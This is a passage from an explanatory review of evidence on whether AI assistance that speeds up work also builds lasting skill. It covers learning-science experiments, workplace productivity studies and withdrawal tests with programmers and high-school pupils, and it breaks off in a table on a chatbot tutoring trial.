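# Productivity gains and skill development: why faster work with AI may not mean greater competence

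## Faster work and greater skill are different quantities

People use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, which write text and computer code and answer questions, for both paid work and study. Some studies measure output with the tool, such as how long a task takes, how many tasks a worker finishes in a day, or how highly judges rate the result. Others measure people's own ability, usually by testing them without the tool. The results can look contradictory because AI help often improves output while leaving people no more capable than before, and sometimes less capable than people who practised without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that most of this apparent disagreement comes from using studies of output to draw conclusions about skill, or the reverse.

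Task speedup is the fall in the time a task takes, or the rise in tasks finished per hour, when a person uses a tool. Assisted performance is how well the person and the tool do together, in quality as well as speed. Unassisted capability is what the person can do in a domain without the tool, including after a delay and on problems they have not met before. Skill formation is a lasting rise in unassisted capability that comes from study, practice or work. Researchers usually look for it with a withdrawal test, in which everyone works without AI after a period when some of them had it.

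Fan uses Y for the immediate output, such as a drafted essay, a piece of code or an answer to a problem. K0 is a person's unassisted capability at the start, K1 is that capability after a period of AI use, and ΔK = K1 − K0 is the change. Task speedup and assisted performance describe Y, while skill formation is a positive ΔK. K includes retention over time and transfer to new problems, so a quiz on the same exercises ten minutes later would capture only part of it. K is also specific to a domain, so a senior programmer who picks up an unfamiliar code library is a learner again with that library.

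These definitions allow Y and ΔK to move together or apart. How they actually move is an empirical question, and the large datasets of AI use that companies publish cannot answer it because they record Y but not K.

### Two junior employees

In a hypothetical example, two junior employees start the same job on the same day, and each needs 10 hours to do a typical task alone. Junior A works without AI and gets steadily faster, taking 6 hours after six months. Junior B uses an AI tool from the first day and takes 4 hours per task throughout. When B then does one task without the tool, it takes 9.5 hours.

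| Invented figures | Junior A (no AI) | Junior B (AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per task at work, first month | 10 | 4 |
| Hours per task at work, sixth month | 6 | 4 |
| Hours per task without AI, sixth month | 6 | 9.5 |
| K0, in unassisted tasks per 100 hours | 10 | 10 |
| K1, in unassisted tasks per 100 hours | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| ΔK | +6.7 | +0.5 |

A productivity dashboard shows B ahead every week. If the six months contain 1,000 working hours and A's time per task falls evenly over those hours, A finishes about 128 tasks and B finishes 250. On the withdrawal test, however, A is more than a third faster than B.

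B's line on the dashboard would also look the same if B had learned a great deal and could now do the task alone in 5 hours. The 4-hour figure is compatible with almost any value of K1, so a manager who wants to know K1 has to measure it. Guessing from assisted work is likely to overestimate how well someone works alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted performance overestimated how well they later did alone.

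The example shows only that the two measurements can rank two people in opposite orders. It doesn't mean B is a worse employee, since B gets more done as long as the tool works and its output is good.

### Performance during practice and learning that lasts

Psychologists drew a similar distinction long before generative AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), a review of several decades of experiments, defines learning as the relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports long-term retention and transfer. Performance is what a teacher or experimenter can observe during practice or just after it, and temporary factors can raise or lower it. A student who crams the night before an exam may perform well the next morning but remember little a month later. Fan equates Y with performance and ΔK with learning.

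The early evidence for distinguishing learning from performance showed that learning can happen without visibly better performance. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, rats explored a maze for ten days with no food at the end, and they kept making errors. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food in the goal box, and the rats' errors dropped almost at once to about the level of a second group that had found food there all along. So the first group had learned the maze during the ten days without a reward.

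The reverse case, where something raises performance but lowers learning, is more relevant to AI. *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) gives a clean example. College students learned to calculate the volumes of four obscure solids. Everyone worked the same practice problems and saw the full solution after each one. One group got the problems in blocks, one solid at a time, as in most textbooks, and the other got them shuffled. During practice, the blocked group got 89% right and the shuffled group 60%. On a test a week later, the blocked group got 20% right and the shuffled group 63%.

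Researchers usually report gaps like these in standard deviations so they can compare results from different tests. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD, so d = 0.5 means the groups' averages are half an SD apart. In the volume experiment, the shuffled group was behind by d = 1.06 in practice and ahead by d = 1.34 on the test. Both gaps are very large for research on teaching.

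The result has held up outside the laboratory. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 54 seventh-grade classes to mostly blocked or mostly mixed worksheets for several months. On an unannounced test a month after the last review, the classes with mixed practice scored 61% and the others 38%. Their explanation is that mathematics requires students to choose a method before they use it. For example, a question about a bug that crawls 24 cm east and then 7 cm north doesn't mention a triangle, so students have to notice that the Pythagorean theorem applies. When every question on a worksheet uses that theorem, students don't practice choosing a method, and they don't discover this gap until the exam.

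Experiments on physical guidance are an even closer parallel to AI help, because they give people an aid and later remove it. In a 1968 study that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, and some had another person physically guide their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon after. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

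These experiments don't show that AI tools have the same effect, since a chatbot is very different from a hand on a joystick and can also explain things. They do show that a rise in Y is weak evidence for a rise in K, which research on AI has not always taken into account. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) points to a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) of 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools. The meta-analysis refers to student learning in its title but reports a gain in academic performance of g = 0.7 (Hedges' g is closely related to Cohen's d). Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success on the task, and they call for tests of retention and transfer instead.

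### Why making practice easier can reduce learning

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow people down or cause more errors during practice but improve what they retain. Examples include shuffling problems, spreading practice over several days, and recalling material rather than rereading it.

*Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (Bjork and Bjork, 2020) explains the pattern with two properties of a memory. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, meaning how connected it is to other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind right now. In this theory, the easier something is to retrieve, the less further practice adds to its storage strength. So the fourth identical problem in a row adds little, because the student still has the method in mind from the third. After a week,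 the method is harder to recall, and retrieving it adds more.

Learners tend not to notice this, because easy practice feels like progress. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of students thought cramming study into one session was more effective than spacing it out.

A difficulty helps only if it sets off the mental processes that support learning and the learner already knows enough to overcome it. Bjork and Bjork complain that people tend to overlook the word "desirable" in "desirable difficulties". A beginner who stares at an error message for an hour without any idea what it means has probably learned very little. The effect of an AI tool on learning therefore depends on which difficulties it removes, and for whom. A user may learn just as much without a tedious search through badly organised files, but much less without trying to work out why a program fails.

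Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside the head. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give everyday examples, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested its effect on memory in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants used a tablet to copy a layout of 12 everyday objects from one window to another, seeing only one window at a time. They could memorise several objects per look or keep looking back, which offloads the memory work onto the screen. When a two-second wait was added before each look, people looked back less, did worse at the copying and did better on a surprise memory test at the end.

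Warning people about the test did not prevent the memory loss when they could offload as much as they liked. But in the third experiment, some participants had to offload as much as possible while knowing that a test was coming, and they avoided almost all of the loss. This suggests the loss comes less from the outside aid than from what people do with the attention it frees. However, these experiments tested memory for pictures within a single session, so they provide only limited evidence about professional skill over several years. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) calls worries about long-term harm from offloading mainly speculative at present, and notes that some of the short-term findings have not always replicated.

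A reminder or a calculator takes over one piece of a task, while a chatbot can take over nearly all of it, including the planning and the checking. When the person accepts the result without further thought, this becomes delegation. Fan points out that a tool's design does not determine how much of the thinking its user does. A user can click passively through a tool that gives only hints, or critically examine a finished answer.

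Delegation matters for skill because people learn by doing. People who complete a word pair themselves, supplying "cold" when given "hot", remember it better than those who read the finished pair, and psychologists have repeated this result hundreds of times. Even wrong guesses can help. Soderstrom and Bjork describe experiments in which people saw "whale" and had to predict its partner, "mammal". Almost nobody guessed it, yet they later remembered the pair better than people who had simply studied it. In courses, too, doing exercises predicts results better than reading or watching does. Fan discusses this association as the doer effect, although keener students may also do more exercises. If the effortful parts of a task produce the learning, people who hand those parts to a tool learn less, however good the output. Economists use "learning by doing" for the related fact that workers improve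 at a job by working at it, which raises the separate question of who pays while they are slow.

### Never acquired, lost, or out of use

At least three different situations can leave a person doing badly without AI, and people often call all of them "deskilling". *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a paper on whether to keep workers involved as AI improves, separates "never-skilling" from deskilling and adds a third term, "mis-skilling", which roughly means learning the wrong thing.

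Junior B never acquired the skill. B could not do the task quickly at the start and still can't. B's ΔK is slightly positive, so comparing B with B's own past would show no harm. The shortfall appears only in comparison with Junior A, who shows what six months of practice might have produced. Many experiments on AI and learning make the same kind of comparison, between a group that practises with AI and a group that practises without it. When the AI group scores lower at the end, its members have usually learned less rather than lost skill they already had.

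Only someone who started with a high K0 can lose a skill. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a senior employee, C, could do the task alone in 5 hours, then used AI for a year, and now needs 8 hours without it. C may have lost some of the skill, which would be deskilling in the strict sense, or may still have it but be out of practice. In Bjork and Bjork's account, disuse lowers a memory's retrieval strength, which makes the memory harder to recall but does not erase it. Rapid relearning is one sign that this has happened. If C is back to 5 hours by the third task, most of the skill was still there, but C has probably lost much of it if the task still takes 8 hours after a month of steady practice.

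Some of the slowdown on C's first task may have nothing to do with memory. Florean and colleagues, who study route planning with and without a pen, argue that the pen changes how people plan. When the stops are marked on the map, people can find a route largely by looking. Without the marks, they have to hold the places in mind and plan piece by piece. Someone who loses the aid therefore has to change method as well as work harder, and a test in the first hour will include the slowdown from that change along with any real loss of skill.

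A single withdrawal test cannot distinguish the three situations. Distinguishing them requires measuring skill before AI use begins, a comparison group, and repeated testing after the tool is removed. The remedies also differ. B needs the training they missed, while C, if rusty, may need only an occasional day without the tool. The distinction helps less in an emergency, because someone who would recover the skill by the third task still has to do the first while out of practice.

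## What the productivity studies of AI tools measured

The best-known studies of generative AI at work measured output with the tool (Y in Fan's notation). Most found gains on at least some tasks, but they measured such different things that ranking the gains by size makes little sense. Very few have data on the same people working without the tool afterwards. The main exception is a study of customer support agents, who seem to have learned something from the AI.

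### Experiments with set tasks

In one of the first productivity studies of AI tools, *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang set professional writing tasks online and gave some participants ChatGPT. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports that the people with ChatGPT in that experiment finished faster, and that the less skilled participants accounted for most of the improvement.

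In the same year, Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub, timed 95 developers on a single coding task, writing an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript. The developers who had GitHub Copilot, a product GitHub sells that suggests code as a programmer types, took 55.8% less time than the others. Less experienced developers gained more, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, found that the 55.8% figure was repeated more often than any other productivity figure, although it comes from one two-hour exercise.

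*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a larger experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Although the paper is recent, it tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated. About half of the consultants worked through 18 short tasks about a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and reached the last one in 25.1% less time. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

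The other consultants worked on a business case that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong without careful guidance. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Consultants without AI chose correctly 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had the introduction to prompting. The consultants with AI finished sooner, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence, so measuring only speed and coherence would have shown a gain. A newer model might well get this case right.

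### Counts from real workplaces

Tasks that researchers choose may not resemble ordinary work, so other studies count what people finish in their jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies designed and ran the trials, and gave a random subset of developers a version of Copilot that suggested code completions. Those developers completed 26% more tasks, counted as pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review and merge into the shared code. The standard error was 10.3 points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan.

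Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software firm. An AI tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore while chatting with customers. Most of the rollout happened in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour.

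The study randomised access to the tool only in a pilot with about 50 agents. Otherwise, agents got the tool at different times because training places were limited, and the researchers compared the change in productivity among agents who had it with the change among those who didn't yet. A comparison that doesn't adjust for differences between individual agents and in their experience gives a gain of 24% instead of 15%, partly because the agents who got the tool were already faster than those who never did.

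*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) is the closest equivalent for current tools. It is a study of engineers at Microsoft who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Both tools are agents, which can carry out several steps of programming work by themselves. Over about four months, the engineers merged 24% more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted they would have merged without the tools (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

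The 24% gain is close to the 26% from the older trials, but Microsoft's engineers had already had Copilot for several years, so the 24% comes on top of any gain from Copilot. Multiplying the two (1.26 × 1.24 is about 1.56) would assume that the first gain had lasted and was the same for these engineers. The engineers also chose whether to adopt the tools, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers did check their method by pretending that the rollout had happened three months earlier, and they found no effect, as they should have.

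### Why the headline figures are not comparable

A percentage cut in time per task is not directly comparable to a percentage rise in output. If a task takes 55.8% less time, it takes 44.2% of the original time, so a person who did nothing else could do about 2.3 times as many tasks in the same hours (1 / 0.442). Doing 26% more tasks in the same hours requires cutting the time per task by only about 21%.

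| Study | What the researchers counted | Reported change | Output in the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time to write one program | 55.8% less | 2.26 times |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Time to reach the last of 18 tasks | 25.1% less | 1.34 times |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Tasks completed in the time allowed | 12.2% more | 1.12 times |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer issues resolved per hour | 15% more | 1.15 times |
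| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests | 26% more | 1.26 times |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Merged pull requests per day | 24% more | 1.24 times |

Even on one scale, the numbers measure different things. The two rows for the consultants, for example, come from the same people doing the same work, but the 12.2% is low partly because each person had only 18 tasks to complete. The group without AI completed 82% of them, so the largest possible rise was 21%.

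The coding experiment timed one activity, while the workplace studies counted the results of a whole job. Dubach (2026), a blogger who writes about technology, puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. Take 30%, and suppose that Copilot cuts that part by 55.8% and leaves everything else alone. The whole job then takes 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.442, or about 83% of the original time, and output rises by about 20%. So a 2.3-fold gain at writing code and a 26% gain in finished work could both be right. (I wouldn't read much into how close 20% is to 26%, given how wide the interval around the 26% is.)

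Counts can also rise without any more work getting done, as when a developer splits one large change into two pull requests. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies a productivity gain of more than 2x for individual researchers. That would still be a large gain, but productivity may have risen much less than the amount of code.

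A developer's extra output also may not reach the firm's customers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms and found that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and sent back more changes for revision. The count per developer is therefore a poor guide to what an employer gets. More of the human work also consists of judging code that another person or an AI wrote.

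In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, of which a typical study used five.

### Why novices usually gain most

In the support study, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in issues resolved per hour, but they resolved a slightly smaller share of issues and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Among the consultants, both the lower and higher scorers on an earlier test did better on the shoe tasks with AI, but the lower scorers gained more.

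The simplest explanation is that the tool supplies what weaker workers lack. Suppose that anyone who follows its suggestions can resolve 2 issues an hour. An agent who resolves 1.4 an hour without the tool gains 43%, while one who already resolves 2.2 gains nothing. The first agent can gain this much without learning anything, and would then drop back to 1.4 as soon as the suggestions stopped.

The timing in the support study fits this explanation. Most of the gain appeared in the first month, with a slight increase in the second and none after that, whereas one would expect learning to build up more gradually. New agents who had the tool from the start reached about 2.5 resolutions per hour in two months, while agents who never had it took eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this as moving faster down the experience curve, but it does not establish that the agents learned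 faster. The curve plots assisted output, so Junior B, who worked quickly with AI and learned almost nothing, would have had an equally impressive one.

The pattern has exceptions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention a study of small businesses in Kenya in which strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it. At Microsoft, both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers. Novices gain from a tool when they can follow it blindly and still do well enough. When users have to separate good advice from bad, as they probably did in Kenya, people who already know the work have the advantage.

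### What happened when the support agents lost the tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw that their main result could reflect either lasting skill or growing reliance on the tool. If the agents had only come to rely on the tool, they should have been no faster without it than they were before they started using it, and perhaps slower. The researchers could check this during the AI system's occasional crashes.

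The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and did not always affect everyone. An agent who logged in after a crash might get no suggestions while a colleague who had signed in earlier still got them. One outage happened on 10 September 2020, when an engineer crashed the system with a load test. The share of chats without any suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to almost 100%. The researchers used the AI firm's reports to find the large outages, and compared the length of chats during them with the length of chats from before the agents had the tool. They used length because they didn't have data on whether individual chats had solved the problem.

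Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when the system was working than before the agents had the tool, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages. It is unlikely that agents worked faster without the AI than with it. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been easier than usual. The result is much better evidence that the agents kept some improvement than of how much they kept.

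Two further patterns make learning more plausible. First, agents were not much faster than before if an outage came one month after they got the tool, but they were clearly faster if it came after three months. Learning should build gradually like this, whereas the assisted gain appeared almost at once. Second, the improvement during outages occurred only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, and not among those who had often ignored them, even after months of access.

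This second pattern also helps answer the objection that people get faster at a job anyway. The agents who ignored the suggestions gained months of experience too, and their chats did not get shorter during outages. But the agents chose how closely to follow the tool, and the researchers didn't randomise this. Newer agents followed it somewhat more than senior ones at first, and they have more room to improve with or without AI. Keen learners may also be more willing to try suggestions.

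Chat length is a narrow measure, since a shorter chat may mean that the agent solved the problem sooner or gave up sooner. An outage of a few hours also can't show how well the agents would have worked after a month without the tool, or on new kinds of problems. It is a withdrawal test only in a limited sense, because it happened by accident and speed was the only outcome measured. I think it's still reasonable to take the result as a sign of some skill formation, particularly because the agents were doing their real jobs and didn't know that anyone would use the outage as a test.

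This particular tool could plausibly teach agents. The AI firm trained it on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. When a new agent needed help, it could therefore show what an expert would probably say next, such as a question that narrows down the fault. The agent then saw how the customer reacted. An expert's example followed by immediate feedback is better instruction than agents got before, when they had a short coaching session each week and managers often just told them to bring their handling time down without explaining how.

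The support agents also kept doing much of the thinking. They followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and about a third of chats had no suggestions, so they regularly practiced without help. The suggested replies were short enough to read and remember. A developer, however, can merge several hundred lines of working code from a coding agent without reading them, and may learn very little. The outage evidence therefore supports the claim that people can learn from AI while working, but it doesn't necessarily apply to tools that do the whole task.

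### Feeling faster and being faster

Most people who use AI at work don't time their tasks or have a comparison group, so they judge its effect by how the work feels. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that compared such impressions with recorded times. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's abstract, which describes 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects involved. They completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

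The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This equals 0.84 times the output in the same hours, the measure used in the table above. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The sample was small, and the sixteen developers were experts working on code they knew very well, so they probably had the least to gain from an assistant. The tools they used are also out of date. The slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects developers' speed, and METR doesn't treat it as one. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is now more interesting than the slowdown, because people still rely on similar impressions.

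METR tried to update the estimate with a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it didn't really work. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the researchers think AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest.

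Their reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR found that 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment was therefore missing the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

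In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

The speedup people report from AI can differ from the increase in the value of their work, even when everyone answers honestly. For example, a researcher with a 40-hour week might spend 36 hours on her usual work, at her usual pace, and 4 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 76 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report working 1.9 times as fast. But she would never have built the dashboards by hand, and she now does 10% less of her usual work. If the dashboards are worth about as much as 5 hours of that work, the value of her week's output has risen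 by about 2.5%.

Even the lower figures for value may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

METR's most recent speed study avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a piece of model-training code run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This result can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, which is becoming harder to measure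 as fewer people are willing to work that way. A withdrawal test with experienced developers is likely to meet the same reluctance.

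## Learning a new skill with AI help: experiments that then removed the tool

Outages removed the tool by accident in the support study, but other researchers have removed it deliberately. They randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it (a withdrawal test). Random assignment should make the groups about equally able at the start, so a gap in test scores probably comes from how they practised. Of four main experiments, the smallest of which produced the best-known result, three found that people who practised with AI did worse on the test and one found no difference.

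### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for a reply from one website while processing data from another. None of the participants had used Trio, but all had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding assistants. More than half had been programming for at least seven years.

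Participants had 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks using Trio, a Python library. One was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a correct solution to either task on request. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as fast as they could. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. Its 14 questions tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code does and understand the ideas behind Trio.

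The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27 (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). That is about 15%, although Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 1% of such experiments. The estimate is imprecise because each group had 26 people, and the 95% interval for d runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant's users scored lower on average at every level of programming experience.

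Participants with the AI assistant were also only slightly faster on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Everyone with the assistant finished, but four people without it did not finish the second task in 35 minutes. The time limit may therefore hide some of the benefit, since we don't know how long those four would have needed.

An earlier pilot with 20 people found a clear speedup (d = 1.11) and a larger learning loss (d = 1.7). Shen and Tamkin saw in the screen recordings that people without AI had lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, such as how to format text. They added syntax hints to the main study, which removed some of the work the assistant had saved people in the pilot. Because small pilots also tend to exaggerate effects, they planned the main study for a learning loss half as large as the pilot's. The loss they found was slightly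 smaller than that.

The errors people ran into may explain much of the quiz gap. The median participant without AI hit three errors during the tasks, while the median participant with AI hit one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, and fixing those required the concepts that the quiz later tested. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which test a skill people need when they check code that an AI has written. It was smallest on the questions about reading code, which both groups had done during the tasks. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown, and they didn't assign the number of errors, so the explanation is plausible but untested. It does fit the research on desirable difficulties, since these programmers knew enough Python to recover from most of their mistakes.

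### Six ways of using the assistant

The average for the AI group combines people who used the assistant very differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Started with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
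| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the three low-scoring patterns of AI use averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the other patterns averaged about 69%, for an overall average of 51%. People without an assistant scored 15 points higher than that, or about 66%. By this rough calculation, the programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who had no AI. Only one pattern averaged well above 66%, and it included just two people.

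The two people who scored 86% began as the delegators did, by having the assistant write the code, but then asked it questions about what it had written. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, those questions may not explain why the two scored so far above the delegators' 39%. A programmer who asks how the code works may be more curious than one who doesn't, or may already understand similar libraries, and might have scored well with any method. The low scores are ambiguous for the same reason. People who repeatedly asked for fixes took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Relying on the assistant may have kept them from learning, or they may have relied on it because they were lost from the start.

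Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it. Retyping takes longer, but it doesn't require understanding the code.

### Objections to the programming experiment

Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that their quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what anyone remembered a week later. They agree that skill ideally forms over months or years, and they call for longer studies. The gap between the groups might grow or shrink with time. In the joystick study, guidance looked helpful at first and its disadvantage appeared only after six weeks, whereas the programmers with AI were already behind within the hour. But people who never use Trio again will probably forget most of it, and the gap would then close because neither group knew much.

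The quiz also didn't ask participants to write code, even though writing code was the task. Shen and Tamkin left out such questions because small syntax errors would have affected the scores, and a programmer can fix those with a quick search. They also expect low-level coding to matter less as AI tools spread. The omission is reasonable if the aim is to test whether people could judge Trio code. But we still don't know whether the assistant's users would have been slower at writing a third Trio program alone. Shen and Tamkin suggest a further task as an alternative test.

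The chat assistant was already outdated when the paper came out, because coding agents need much less input from the user. Shen and Tamkin did not test an agent, but they expect agents to harm learning more, so they regard their result as a lower bound. They reason that composing a question makes people think about the task, and some participants spent several minutes on a single question. The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, wonders why they used GPT-4o when better models existed, and whether a stronger one would have spared its users some problems. It might have, but if the programmers learned Trio by fixing problems, a stronger model would give them even less practice.

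Goedecke also argues that the study doesn't rule out time savings from AI, because about half the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code. He calculates that AI users were 25% faster when those people are excluded. He is right that few professionals would retype the code. However, after excluding participants for how they behaved, random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups, so the 25% is only a rough indication of what people who paste might save.

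The participants had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat $150, the instructions emphasised speed, and nobody's job depended on the library. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge this. The weak incentive may have affected the two groups differently, because people without AI had to learn some Trio to finish the tasks, while people with AI could avoid learning it. Programmers who expected to use Trio at work might have asked more questions, and the gap between the groups might have been smaller.

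Goedecke also objects that someone who learns less from each task but completes more tasks may learn more overall. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, they need to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). He doesn't claim that this happens, and in the experiment it probably didn't, even among the delegators, who were the fastest users. They took 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for people without AI, which would let them do about 18% more tasks in the same time. But they scored 39% on the quiz, compared with about 66% for people without AI. If the quiz score is a fair measure of learning per task, they would have needed to do about 70% more tasks to learn as much. An agent that turns a day's work into an hour's would raise the number of tasks far more, but it would probably also reduce what the user learns from each one.

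Even so, Goedecke thinks the main conclusion is correct and rather obvious: people who hand a whole problem to a model learn less about it than people who solve it themselves.

### An unrestricted chatbot and a guided tutor

Two of the doubts about the programming study do not apply to a school experiment whose pupils had a reason to learn and did not choose which kind of AI help they got. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school either one of two chatbots based on GPT-4 or no chatbot during mathematics lessons in autumn 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design most fully.

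About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems with or without a chatbot, depending on the condition the researchers had assigned to their whole class. Finally, they took an exam without laptops, books or notes, in which each problem was similar to one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

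One chatbot worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt included the problem and an instruction to tutor the pupil, but did not forbid giving the answer. The other, a guided tutor, also had the correct solution and a list of common pupil mistakes supplied by the teachers. It was instructed to ask what the pupil had tried, give small hints first and never reveal the full solution.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
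|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% (48% higher) | 27% (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65% (127% higher) | 32% (no detectable difference) |

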